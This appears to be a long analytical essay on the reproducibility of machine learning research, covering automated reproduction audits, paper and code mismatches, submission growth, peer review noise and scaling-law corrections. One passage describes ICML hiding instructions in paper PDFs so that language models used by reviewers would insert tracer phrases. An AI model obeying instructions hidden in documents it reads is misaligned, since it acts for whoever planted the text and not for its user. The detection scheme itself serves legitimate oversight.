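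The program confirmed more than 40% of the claims for 34 papers, and more than 80% for only eight. It ran into missing files, incomplete instructions, software libraries that no longer worked together, and results that differed from the published ones. Four papers relied on models that were no longer online, so nobody can repeat their experiments exactly.

程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same two counts but says they refer to 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. This changes the share of papers with more than 80% of their claims confirmed only slightly, from 8% to about 9%. The article also says that the other 58 papers can no longer be reproduced, but that doesn't follow, because these are the papers for which the program confirmed 40% of the claims or less. A paper with ten claims would be among the 58 if the program confirmed four and never tested the other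 six.

Untested claims lowered the scores considerably. According to 机器之心, the program confirmed 28% to 30% of the claims for the median paper. When SAI left out experiments that hadn't run, had stopped early or needed better hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. For example, if the program confirms three of a paper's ten claims, contradicts or fails to confirm three, and can't test four, the paper scores 30% with the untested claims and 50% without them.

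Better hardware would have been expensive. SAI estimated a median cost of about $8,900 to rerun all of a paper's experiments at Google Cloud's list prices. The estimate was over $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and almost $2.2 million for one. SAI has an interest in showing that papers need more checking, since it develops the tool that checks them.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues mostly compared papers with their code instead of repeating the experiments. They drew a random sample of 100 experimental papers from the conference, which makes their figures easier to generalize than those for ICML's oral presentations. Of these, 87 had released code, which the group's program, AuditOwl, searched for the parts that had produced the published results. In only 8% of the papers, it found those parts for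 every result it traced.

AuditOwl also reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Most were missing pieces of code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. For about half the findings, the program wrote a small test that people could run to check it.

Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial, so false alarms can't explain most of the 609 discrepancies. But their check can't show how many discrepancies the program missed. AuditOwl may also have overlooked code that was there, in which case the 8% would be too low.

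### Agents with small budgets

Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, organized a much larger test from 15 July to 2 August 2026. They invited people to pick papers accepted at ICML 2026, have coding agents try to reproduce them, and publish a logbook of each attempt. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about three per paper.

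An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of these papers and rated 266 of them (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23%, it found at least one claim that an agent had falsified or contested. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because something was missing or the test was too small.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* asked the agents to run at least one substantial experiment for each claim that allowed it. If a paper had no released code, the agents had to write their own. They could replace a commercial language model with a similar open one, unless the commercial model was the paper's contribution. They had to label a much smaller or artificial experiment as "toy" and explain why the real one wasn't feasible.

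The first 750 applicants could each get $20 in computing credit, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Each credit is about 0.2% of SAI's median estimate of the cost of rerunning a whole paper. Participants could spend their own money, and many claims are cheaper to test than a whole paper, but few people would have repeated a large training run.

The rewards may also have influenced what people tested. According to the organizers' page, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), verified claims counted on a public leaderboard. Participants who wanted a high rank therefore had reason to choose claims that were easy to confirm. A separate prize of $500 in computing credit for the best falsification or negative result also gave them some reason to look for mistakes. The organizers read logbooks themselves to pick the winners, but the automated judge produced the overall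 figures.

Two logbooks show that a verdict on a paper's claims can reveal little about its main idea. In one, *Falsification logbook*, a participant declared all six claims of a paper on language models' reasoning false after a few seconds of arithmetic. The participant didn't run a language model, but only compared the paper's statements with its tables. For example, the paper reported that performance fell by 45% on harder problems, while the participant calculated a fall of 26 points, or 35%. If the participant is right, the paper needs a correction, but its experiment may still be reproducible, and performance does fall a lot on harder problems.

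In the other, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant gave a language model ten problems and found that it didn't solve more of them with several tries each. The participant argued that this was a reasonable substitute for the paper's experiment, because most papers on language models claim better accuracy or something similar. But the test didn't use the paper's method, so the outcome would have been the same whether or not the method worked. The participant, however, expected credit only for a toy result.

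Better attempts found real problems. Abid lists a flawed theorem, a counterexample that appears only in longer experiments, a loss in the code that didn't match the one in the theory, and a score distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equally long so that a network can process them together. Some authors confirmed the findings and began to correct their papers.

Reviewers later disproved some of the agents' claimed falsifications, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In each of those cases, either at least one team was wrong or the teams had tested different things.

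### How the choice of test changes the answer

The same set of papers can look fairly reliable or very unreliable depending on how much of each paper has to pass. The table gives a lenient and a strict result for each check. The SAI percentages are out of all 105 papers.

| Check | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* | 50% at least partly reproduced | 27% fully reproduced |
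| SAI, as reported by 机器之心 | 32% had over 40% of claims confirmed | 8% had over 80% of claims confirmed |
| Iversen and colleagues | 87% released code | 8% had code for every traced result |
| Open challenge, as reported by Abid | 51% had at least one verified claim | 12% fully reproduced |

A paper is less likely to pass a standard when every one of its results must meet it. Suppose authors include the right code for each result 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a paper has the right code for all its results is 90% if it has one result, 35% if it has ten (0.9¹⁰) and 8% if it has 24. AuditOwl's 8% is therefore compatible with most results having code. In practice, missing files often affect several results at once, so the real pattern will be less regular.

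Testing more claims also makes an agent more likely to reject a sound one by mistake. If an agent tests six sound claims and wrongly rejects each with a probability of 5%, the chance that it rejects at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. An error rate of 5% could therefore produce a figure as high as the 23% from the open challenge even if every claim were true. Nobody has measured the error rate there, and some of the problems were real, so we can't infer from the 23% how many papers contain a false claim.

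What counts as a claim also matters. "Our method is more accurate than the baseline" and "our method reaches 84.3%" are both claims, but a run that reaches 83.9% may confirm the first and contradict the second. Raff would have accepted both. If the program also turns minor statements, such as the number of tasks in a dataset, into claims, a paper's score may depend more on them than on its main idea.

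The checks also treated missing code differently. Raff didn't need any, and the agents in the open challenge had to work without it when none was available. SAI completed runs for about as many papers as had public code. If papers without code are harder to reproduce, leaving them out makes the result look better. But a theoretical paper may have no code because it has no experiments, so not every missing repository should count as a failure.

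None of these checks establishes what share of published results is false. To refute a result, someone has to run a fair version of the experiment and get a clearly different outcome. When an agent fails because it runs out of money or can't find a file, that is some evidence of how hard the work is to build on, but hardly any evidence about whether the claim is true.

### When the code does something else

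In *SCICOQA* (2026), Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected cases in which a paper and its code disagree, using complaints on GitHub and reports by people who had tried to reproduce papers. They confirmed 92 cases from 72 papers and sorted them into differences, paper omissions and code omissions.

A difference means that the code conflicts with the paper's description. Differences made up 55% of the real cases. In one example, a paper describes a layer that multiplies a signal f by a number σ and then adds another number μ. Two small networks calculate σ and μ. The published code first passes both numbers through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which limits them to values between 0 and 1.

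Suppose the signal is 2 and the small networks produce σ = 3 and μ = −1. The formula in the paper gives 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. The code changes σ to 0.95 and μ to 0.27, which gives about 2.2. The paper's layer can enlarge a signal, reverse its sign or shift it downward, but the code's layer can only shrink a signal and shift it upward. Anyone who reimplemented the formula would unknowingly have built a different network.

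A paper omission is an important part of the code that the paper doesn't mention, such as the changes Engstrom and colleagues found in PPO's code.

A code omission is a step that the paper describes but the code lacks. SAI found one in a paper with a table of reliability scores, which a language model judge had supposedly assigned. According to 机器之心, the released code contained neither that model nor any program that could calculate the scores. Outsiders therefore can't check the scores, though they may be correct.

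SAI found another mismatch in a paper that advertised training only 0.77% of a model's weights. The authors released a model with 6.31% of its weights trained, about eight times as many. If the published scores came from that model, readers would underestimate how many weights were trained to get them, even if they could reproduce the scores exactly.

Such mismatches can arise without dishonesty. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that the person who writes the paper may not have written the code. Authors also simplify a description to make it readable, or change the code after writing about it. Because the cases come from people who happened to notice and report them, we can't use them to estimate how common mismatches are.

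Their definition excludes details they consider trivial, such as a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is usually reasonable, but Adam's epsilon is such a constant, and its value can affect results. A program that followed this definition would ignore some of the incidental details that matter most to someone rebuilding a method.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych also tested how well 22 language models could find the mismatches. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real cases (46.7%). Newer models and agents that can run the code may do better. The models had particular trouble with details that the paper omitted. This is a serious limitation, because papers are likely to omit folk knowledge too.

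The paper itself can also contain mistakes. 程 describes a 2025 study in which a program based on GPT-5 looked for objective errors in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. It flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. About 54% of the errors were in mathematics and formulas, which people working from the paper would copy into their own code. Most of the errors seem to have been less serious, since only about 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers had a flagged error that might change how readers interpret the results.

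### Better documentation but less code

It is unclear whether published results are becoming easier to reproduce. A 2026 study of 56,800 publications estimated that reproducibility rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, based on how well the publications documented their work. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) reports that the share of NeurIPS papers with public code also rose, from 49.1% in 2018 to 69.7% in 2019.

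More recently, Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. They found that the share with public code dropped markedly in 2025 at all five, after starting to decline in 2023 at CVPR and ICLR. The share of papers on subjects that call for experiments was rising, so a shift toward theoretical papers doesn't explain the drop.

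These findings don't directly contradict each other. The estimate from documentation ends in 2024, and most of the fall in code sharing came in 2025. A paper can also give its hyperparameters, data and hardware in full without sharing any code, so documentation could have kept improving at CVPR and ICLR even after authors there began to share less code.

The estimate of 64% also assumes that better documentation makes results reproducible, and doesn't mean that anyone obtained the results of 64% of the papers. Raff found that papers that stated their hyperparameters were easier to rebuild, which supports part of this assumption. But Raff also compared the 63.5% success rate with an earlier documentation-based estimate of only 26%. The two figures cover different papers, so they don't prove that the earlier method was wrong, but they show how far such an estimate might be from what people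 achieve.

Raff found no link between a paper's year and the chance of reproducing it. Raff's sample ends in 2017, so it doesn't show whether reproducibility improved after that.

Some of the recent fall in code sharing could be temporary, because authors sometimes release their code well after the conference, and those with papers from 2025 have had the least time to do so. Iversen and colleagues found that even after the fall, most experimental papers at NeurIPS came with some code. The larger problem there was that the code seldom covered everything in the paper.

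Hicsonmez and colleagues have often heard that code is missing because its developer has left or a company doesn't want to disclose it. Some companies compromise by releasing only the trained weights and the code for testing them. Outsiders can then confirm the model's score but, as with RelGNN, they can't find out how the authors tuned it. The share of papers with public weights has fallen too, though less sharply than the share with code.

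## Whether the pace of publication is to blame

Conferences received more papers than ever in the same years that the share of papers with public code fell. Rushing may have contributed, since authors in a hurry have less time to clean up their code or tune a baseline. But submissions can also rise because there are more researchers, and a slower schedule would do little about that.

### Submissions to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

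The table combines figures from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), ICLR (2026), and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) by Kim, Deng and colleagues, who worked with ICML's organizers.

| Conference | Earlier count | Later count | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 56% |
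| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% |

ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions, of which 23,918 were main-track papers and 743 were position papers. *算力之外的博弈* (陈, 2026) gives only the main-track figure, which had nearly doubled from 12,107 the year before.

A much larger figure for ICLR 2027, 60,000 submissions, is unconfirmed. It comes from an October 2026 Mastodon post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026), and ICLR's organizers had not posted a count on their blog by late November. The post included a screenshot in which another researcher, Denny Zhou, said that the 60,000 was more than in all previous years combined. A table in the screenshot lists 55,972 for 2026, which can't be that year's count, because the organizers reported 19,525. The 55,972 is probably the running total since 2013, as the yearly counts add up to roughly 56,000. The 60,000 may also include incomplete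 submissions, which the official count for 2026 leaves out.

All these counts overstate the number of different papers, because authors often resubmit rejected ones. If a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance each time and its authors never give up, they will submit it four times on average.

The counts also don't show that individual researchers are working faster. ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review, so many papers came from newcomers. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers. But the number of papers per faculty member has also risen. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML organizers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. ICLR's organizers think competition for jobs pushes even established researchers to produce more papers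 with AI tools, but they add that much of the growth came before those tools were good enough to matter.

### How standards can fall without cheating

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) used a computer model to explore how rewards for publishing could lower standards. The model has 100 imaginary laboratories. Each has a level of effort e between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes over its studies. In each round, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

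h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e,

so more careful laboratories do fewer studies. One in ten of the ideas they study is true. A study of a true idea gives a positive result with probability W, which is 0.8 at the start. A study of a false idea gives a positive result with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

so careful laboratories have fewer false alarms. Laboratories can publish only positive results, and they get the same credit for each one, whether or not it is true.

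The formulas give the following averages for 1,000 rounds, with a careful laboratory at the model's starting effort of 75 and a hasty one at the minimum.

| | Careful laboratory (e = 75) | Hasty laboratory (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 625 | 1,000 |
| True positive results | 50 | 80 |
| False positive results | 28 | 600 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

The hasty laboratory publishes 680 results and the careful one publishes 78. Some of the difference comes from doing more studies, but most of it comes from false positives.

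After each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and opens a new laboratory that copies the methods of whichever has the most credit, with small random changes. This represents how successful groups train more of the next generation's leaders and attract more imitators. A laboratory that happens to take slightly less care publishes more, so new laboratories are more likely to copy it. Over many rounds, the average effort falls toward the minimum.

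New group leaders in the model do research the way their successful supervisors did, and may believe it is the right way. Nobody in the model cheats or deliberately cuts corners.

Smaldino and McElreath then let the laboratories repeat each other's studies. If a result failed to replicate, the laboratory that had published it lost far more credit than it had gained. This slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it.

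### Which assumptions fit machine learning

Machine learning researchers seldom publish failures, and they can gain by skipping ablations. Some supervisors select people by their number of publications. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026) describes a Chinese appeal for "slow research" that asked university teachers not to judge graduate applicants by how many papers they had. Public opinion turned sharply against the appeal within a month.

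Credit works differently in machine learning, though. Muon's inventors released it in a blog post and gained more from it than most authors gain from a conference paper, because other people could use it. Public code also means that testing many methods costs less than running a laboratory experiment. Few ideas in deep learning are simply true or false. For example, a new optimizer that saves a lot of time on small models may save almost none on large ones.

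The model also leaves out the loss of sound ideas. When a laboratory reduces its effort, W stays at 0.8, so the laboratory is no more likely to overlook a true idea. The hasty laboratory in the table finds more true ideas than the careful one, although they are hard to pick out among 600 false results. But in deep learning, a group that tries only five settings is more likely to miss a method that works. The model can therefore explain why unreliable gains accumulate, but not how a missing detail leads researchers to drop a sound idea.

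Smaldino and McElreath also collected estimates of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, from psychology and related sciences between 1960 and 2011. For small effects, average power was only 24%, and it stayed about the same over the five decades despite repeated warnings. This is better evidence that poor methods can persist than that they get worse.

### What happens when reviewers have too much to read

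If reviewers have less time for each paper, careless work becomes less risky for its authors. Between 2025 and 2026, submissions to ICLR rose by 68% but the number of reviewers rose by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674, according to ICLR's fact sheet. At four reviews per paper, the average reviewer's load would have risen from about 2.5 reviews to 3.6. The number of area chairs nearly doubled, from 823 to 1,634, so at least 811 of them had not done the job the year before. NeurIPS's chairs say growth makes reviewing noisier, partly because they have to recruit less experienced people.

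NeurIPS has measured the noise in its peer review twice. In 2014, its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, so if they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of that year's submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

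NeurIPS received over five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, yet its decisions were no more arbitrary. This is the best evidence against the idea that growth makes reviewing worse. But submissions have more than doubled since 2021, and the quality of reviewing may have declined.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of review quality, because careful reviewers can disagree about whether an idea is important and careless ones can overlook the same mistake. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews pointed out a flaw that the researchers had planted. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 papers seven years later and found that reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations for accepted papers, but did somewhat for rejected ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognizing poor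 papers but not at recognizing good ones.

Noise in reviewing may itself increase the number of submissions. ICML's organizers worry that unreliable scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers and hope for luck. A paper with a 25% chance at each conference has a 58% chance of getting into at least one of three (1 − 0.75³), so authors can benefit from resubmitting a paper without improving it. The extra submissions take up more of the reviewers' time.

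In 2026, ICML found that some reviewers were handing over their work to language models. The conference had two policies. One banned the models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and the conference did not impose the ban on anyone who had asked for the looser policy. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organizers checked the ban by hiding instructions in each paper's PDF. These told a language model to include two phrases in its review, picked at random from a list of 170,000. The check exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model.

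Of these people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. ICML punished them by rejecting the 497 papers linked to them, regardless of the papers' quality.

The hidden phrases mostly catch people who give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the form. In an anonymous survey, Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Common reasons were workload and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Reviewers who responded may differ from those who didn't, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

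It is less clear that this harmed the decisions. Kim and colleagues also assigned some of the papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. Acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores were almost the same under both. But many reviewers ignored the ban on language models, so the experiment can't show how the decisions would have turned out without them. The violations are good evidence that many reviewers feel short of time, but they aren't good evidence that more bad papers are accepted.

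### Bengio's case for a slower process

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, argued in the blog post "Time to Rethink the Publication Process in Machine Learning" (2020) that the field had become too competitive and too fast. Students were hurrying to publish before somebody else had the same idea. It seemed to Bengio that they finished their doctorates with at least 50% more papers than students had 20 or 30 years earlier. Conference deadlines added to the pressure, and people submitted work they hadn't had time to check properly. He wanted researchers to have more time to think about hard problems.

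Bengio proposed that authors send their papers to a journal whenever the work is ready. The journal would review them quickly, and conferences would then choose from the papers it had reviewed. An author who needed two more weeks for an ablation could take them without waiting months for the next deadline. Bengio based the argument mainly on his long experience in the field, not on a comparison of hurried and unhurried papers.

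*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal begun in 2022, works similarly. Authors can submit at any time, and reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims, giving novelty less weight than most conferences do. NeurIPS selected 64 TMLR papers for presentation at its 2026 conference, along with 24 from two other journals. By comparison, its main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025.

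These figures show that publishing without deadlines is possible on a small scale, but not that it produces more reliable papers. Even if TMLR's papers proved easier to reproduce, that might be because careful authors prefer a journal that emphasizes evidence. TMLR also aims for quick decisions, so it tests publishing without deadlines more than publishing slowly.

### The same complaints before the boom

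Researchers made similar complaints when the field was tiny. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND, which made simple code sound intelligent. McDermott also criticized papers about ambitious programs that their authors had only partly built, and thought the field badly needed careful reports of failures, much the same request that Lee made 50 years later.

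In a 1988 editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*, Pat Langley asked for more systematic experiments, in which researchers would vary one part of a method or task and measure the effect. Rahimi and Recht made much the same appeal, for simple, controlled experiments, about 30 years later.

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) provide stronger evidence in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, because they checked whether results had improved. They collected published scores for search engines on shared sets of documents and queries. Between 1998 and 2008, dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but there was little sign that search had improved over the decade. The papers often compared their systems with baselines that were worse than the median system in the public contests that had introduced the data.

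Suppose ten papers each report a gain of 5%. If each builds on the one before, the total gain is 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). If they all start from the same weak baseline, the best may be only 5% better than that baseline and well behind a system from ten years earlier.

These search engine researchers worked long before conferences received 20,000 papers, so weak baselines can take hold without rapid growth. Deadlines could still be to blame, though, because these researchers also published mainly at annual conferences. We also can't tell from complaints whether a problem is getting worse. Researchers complained about the first reviews for ICLR 2027 as well, according to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026).

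### Psychology has similar trouble without the deadlines

Psychologists publish mainly in journals, which take submissions all year and often ask for several rounds of revision. Their results are often hard to reproduce too, so conference deadlines are probably not the main problem in deep learning.

Published results in psychology often can't be fully reproduced. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they also had to work out how the original researchers had cleaned the data and which participants they had excluded.

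Authors fully shared the final data for 74.6% of articles but the raw data for only 46.3%. Similarly, RelGNN's trained models were public, but its tuning was not.

The teams found at least one error in about 63% of the articles. In roughly a quarter of all the articles, an error could have affected the estimates or their interpretation. The teams fully reproduced 87.5% of the 16 articles whose materials came with clear instructions from the final data, compared with about half of the rest. Brodeur and colleagues caution that authors who write clear instructions may also be better organized in other ways.

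Results have been even harder to confirm by repeating the experiments. In 2015, a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies with new participants and found a significant effect in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals.

We can't tell from these percentages whether psychology or machine learning is more reliable, because the tests differ too much. Still, the comparison suggests that abolishing conference deadlines wouldn't be enough. The comparison doesn't count against Smaldino and McElreath's explanation, though, because psychologists also compete for jobs with lists of publications.

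### How much haste explains

The available measurements up to about 2021 don't show results becoming less reliable as submissions multiplied, which we would expect if growth were the main cause. Raff found no link between a paper's year and the chance of rebuilding its method, and the committees at NeurIPS disagreed about as often in 2021 as in 2014. The recent fall in code sharing is more consistent with growth being the main cause, but it covers only a few years, and companies' secrecy could explain part of it.

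The model also doesn't support blaming growth. It always has 100 laboratories, and none of them faces a deadline. Standards fall in the model because each publication earns credit and others copy successful laboratories. Those conditions existed in psychology and in search engine research, and probably in machine learning well before 2012.

There is a reasonable case that rewards for publishing keep standards low, partly by encouraging haste. The field's growth probably makes this worse by bringing in newcomers faster than experienced people can teach them, but nobody has measured the effect. Some know-how would stay out of papers anyway, because the people who have it keep it secret or can't put it into words, as with the laser builders in the 1970s.

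Bengio's proposal may not help if employers and supervisors go on counting papers, because an author with an extra month may use it to start another paper instead of tuning the baseline. A conference could test whether extra time helps by giving it to a random group of authors, then comparing how many of their results outsiders can reproduce with how many of the other authors' results they can.

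## Whether lost know-how slows progress

AI has advanced very fast despite the field's low standards. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Yet outsiders often can't reproduce the field's published results. The lost knowledge may matter little, or the people behind most of the progress may rely on knowledge that isn't in papers. AI might also be advancing even faster if researchers lost less knowledge.

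*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason to expect fast progress despite poor understanding. Developers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it, so they can keep raising the score without a theory of why it rises. In medicine, practical and ethical limits prevent this kind of rapid trial and error. But developers can't tell from a rising score whether another recipe would have reached the same result with much less computation.

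### Two rules for dividing a computing budget

Training a language model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, doubling the model's size means halving the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for the best split in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues published a different one in 2022. In both rules, the best N is proportional to Cᵃ and the best D to C¹⁻ᵃ, where C is the budget, but the exponent a differs.

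Kaplan's group first estimated the exponent a as 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Hoffmann's group estimated it at about 0.50. The table shows what each exponent implies for a developer whose budget grows a hundredfold.

| Exponent | Growth in model size | Growth in training text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (Kaplan, uncorrected) | 58 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.73 (Kaplan, corrected) | 29 times | 3.5 times |
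| 0.50 (Hoffmann) | 10 times | 10 times |

Hoffmann's group tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion weights, on 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens. Under Kaplan's corrected formula, the same amount of compute would have gone to a model with about 820 billion weights, trained on only 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained with about as much compute. By then, Kaplan's rule had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

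### How warm-up and batch size changed the answer

Hoffmann's group suspected that Kaplan's group got a wrong result because it had not adjusted the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Nobody tested this properly for two years. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one choice after another until they got Hoffmann's. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million weights. The table gives the exponents for one of their two text datasets.

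| Setup | Exponent | Model growth for 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 47 times |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 26 times |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 16 times |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 14 times |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 10 times |

The first correction is to count a language model's last layer, which calculates a score for every possible next token. Kaplan's group left this layer out when counting weights and computation. The omission hardly matters for a big model, but in the smallest ones the layer accounted for about 90% of the computation. Small models therefore looked even smaller than they were, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with the compute budget than it did.

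The second correction concerns learning-rate warm-up. Kaplan's group warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's rule, a model with 10 million weights needs only about 200 million tokens in total, far fewer than the warm-up alone used. Small models therefore had to train on much more text than they should have needed. Larger budgets then seemed to require little extra text, leaving more for bigger models. Porian and colleagues instead warmed up each model for as many tokens as it had weights.

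Batch size caused the rest of the gap. Kaplan's group used batches of about 524,000 tokens, so a model trained on 200 million tokens would get fewer than 400 steps, probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size. They also had to raise Adam's β₂, because gradients from small batches are noisier and Adam has to average them over more steps. The common value of 0.95 averages over roughly 20 steps, and 0.999 over roughly 1,000. At 0.95, the small batches gave poor results, and someone could easily have blamed the batch size instead of β₂.

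Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann's group suspected as the cause when it published the new rule, explained little of the gap. Porian and colleagues matched Hoffmann's exponent with a constant learning rate, although decay did lower the loss. So the field had adopted a better rule before anyone knew why the old one was wrong.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently traced much of the gap to how Kaplan's group counted weights in small models. They did not notice the warm-up problem. They started from Kaplan's corrected exponent of 0.73, so they had a smaller gap to explain.

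Two of the errors almost cancelled out in a graph of loss against computation. Poor training made the small models' losses too high, but undercounting made their computation look lower than it was. As a result, Kaplan's curve nearly matched the one that Porian and colleagues got after all their corrections.

Kaplan's paper gave the batch size and the warm-up, so this wasn't lost know-how. Porian and colleagues point out that one of the paper's graphs even shows the best training length falling below the warm-up for many budgets. More complete reporting wouldn't have prevented the mistake, but the details Kaplan's paper gave did help others find the cause. Critics of hurried papers could reasonably say that more tuning would have caught it. Porian and colleagues' search for good hyperparameters took only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/2,900 of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

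Supporters of open competition can point out that a rival group replaced the rule within about two years. Until then, developers who followed the old rule trained models that were too large on too little text.

### An error in one of Chinchilla's own fits

Hoffmann's group had estimated its rule in three ways. The third was to fit a formula for the loss,

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few weights and too little text. The best division of the budget follows from the formula, with a = β/(α + β).

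Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to check this fit without the original data. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and computation from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's color. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 70 training tokens per weight, although the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's group had used for Chinchilla itself.

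Hoffmann's group also reported a suspiciously narrow uncertainty range for *a*, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500.

Hoffmann's group confirmed that the cause was its fitting program, which had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. It also stopped early in the repeated fits that measured the uncertainty, so those fits gave nearly the same results. Rounding added to the error, because the paper gives β as 0.28 while comments in its source files give 0.2849. For 100 billion tokens, that difference alone changes the text penalty by about 13%.

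With the error fixed, Besiroglu and colleagues got a = 0.51 and about 20 tokens per weight, in agreement with the other two methods. The practical advice was sound, so the error did not affect a developer who copied Chinchilla. But someone who used the published formula would have trained a model that was too small on too much text. Other researchers had also relied on the formula's numbers in theoretical work. Researchers still debate how to fit such rules, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites new work on systematic biases in the second of the three methods.

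The corrected formula also gives a rough estimate of how much computation Kaplan's rule could waste. At Chinchilla's budget, it predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.04 for the model with 820 billion weights. A developer training on 20 tokens per weight could reach 2.04 with about 15% of that computation. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the data, because few of the models used to fit the formula had much more than 16 billion weights.

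### Where the efficiency gains came from

Researchers have tried to estimate how much each advance contributed to the fall in the computation needed. A new method that matches an old one with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by changing parts of a small modern transformer back to older versions, including the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the layers that rescale signals. Most of the newer parts had each contributed a gain of less than 2 times. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, gives 21.7 times, but all the changes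 together brought a gain of only 7.9 times. Even with generous estimates for better data and other advances the researchers did not test, the total was about 76 times.

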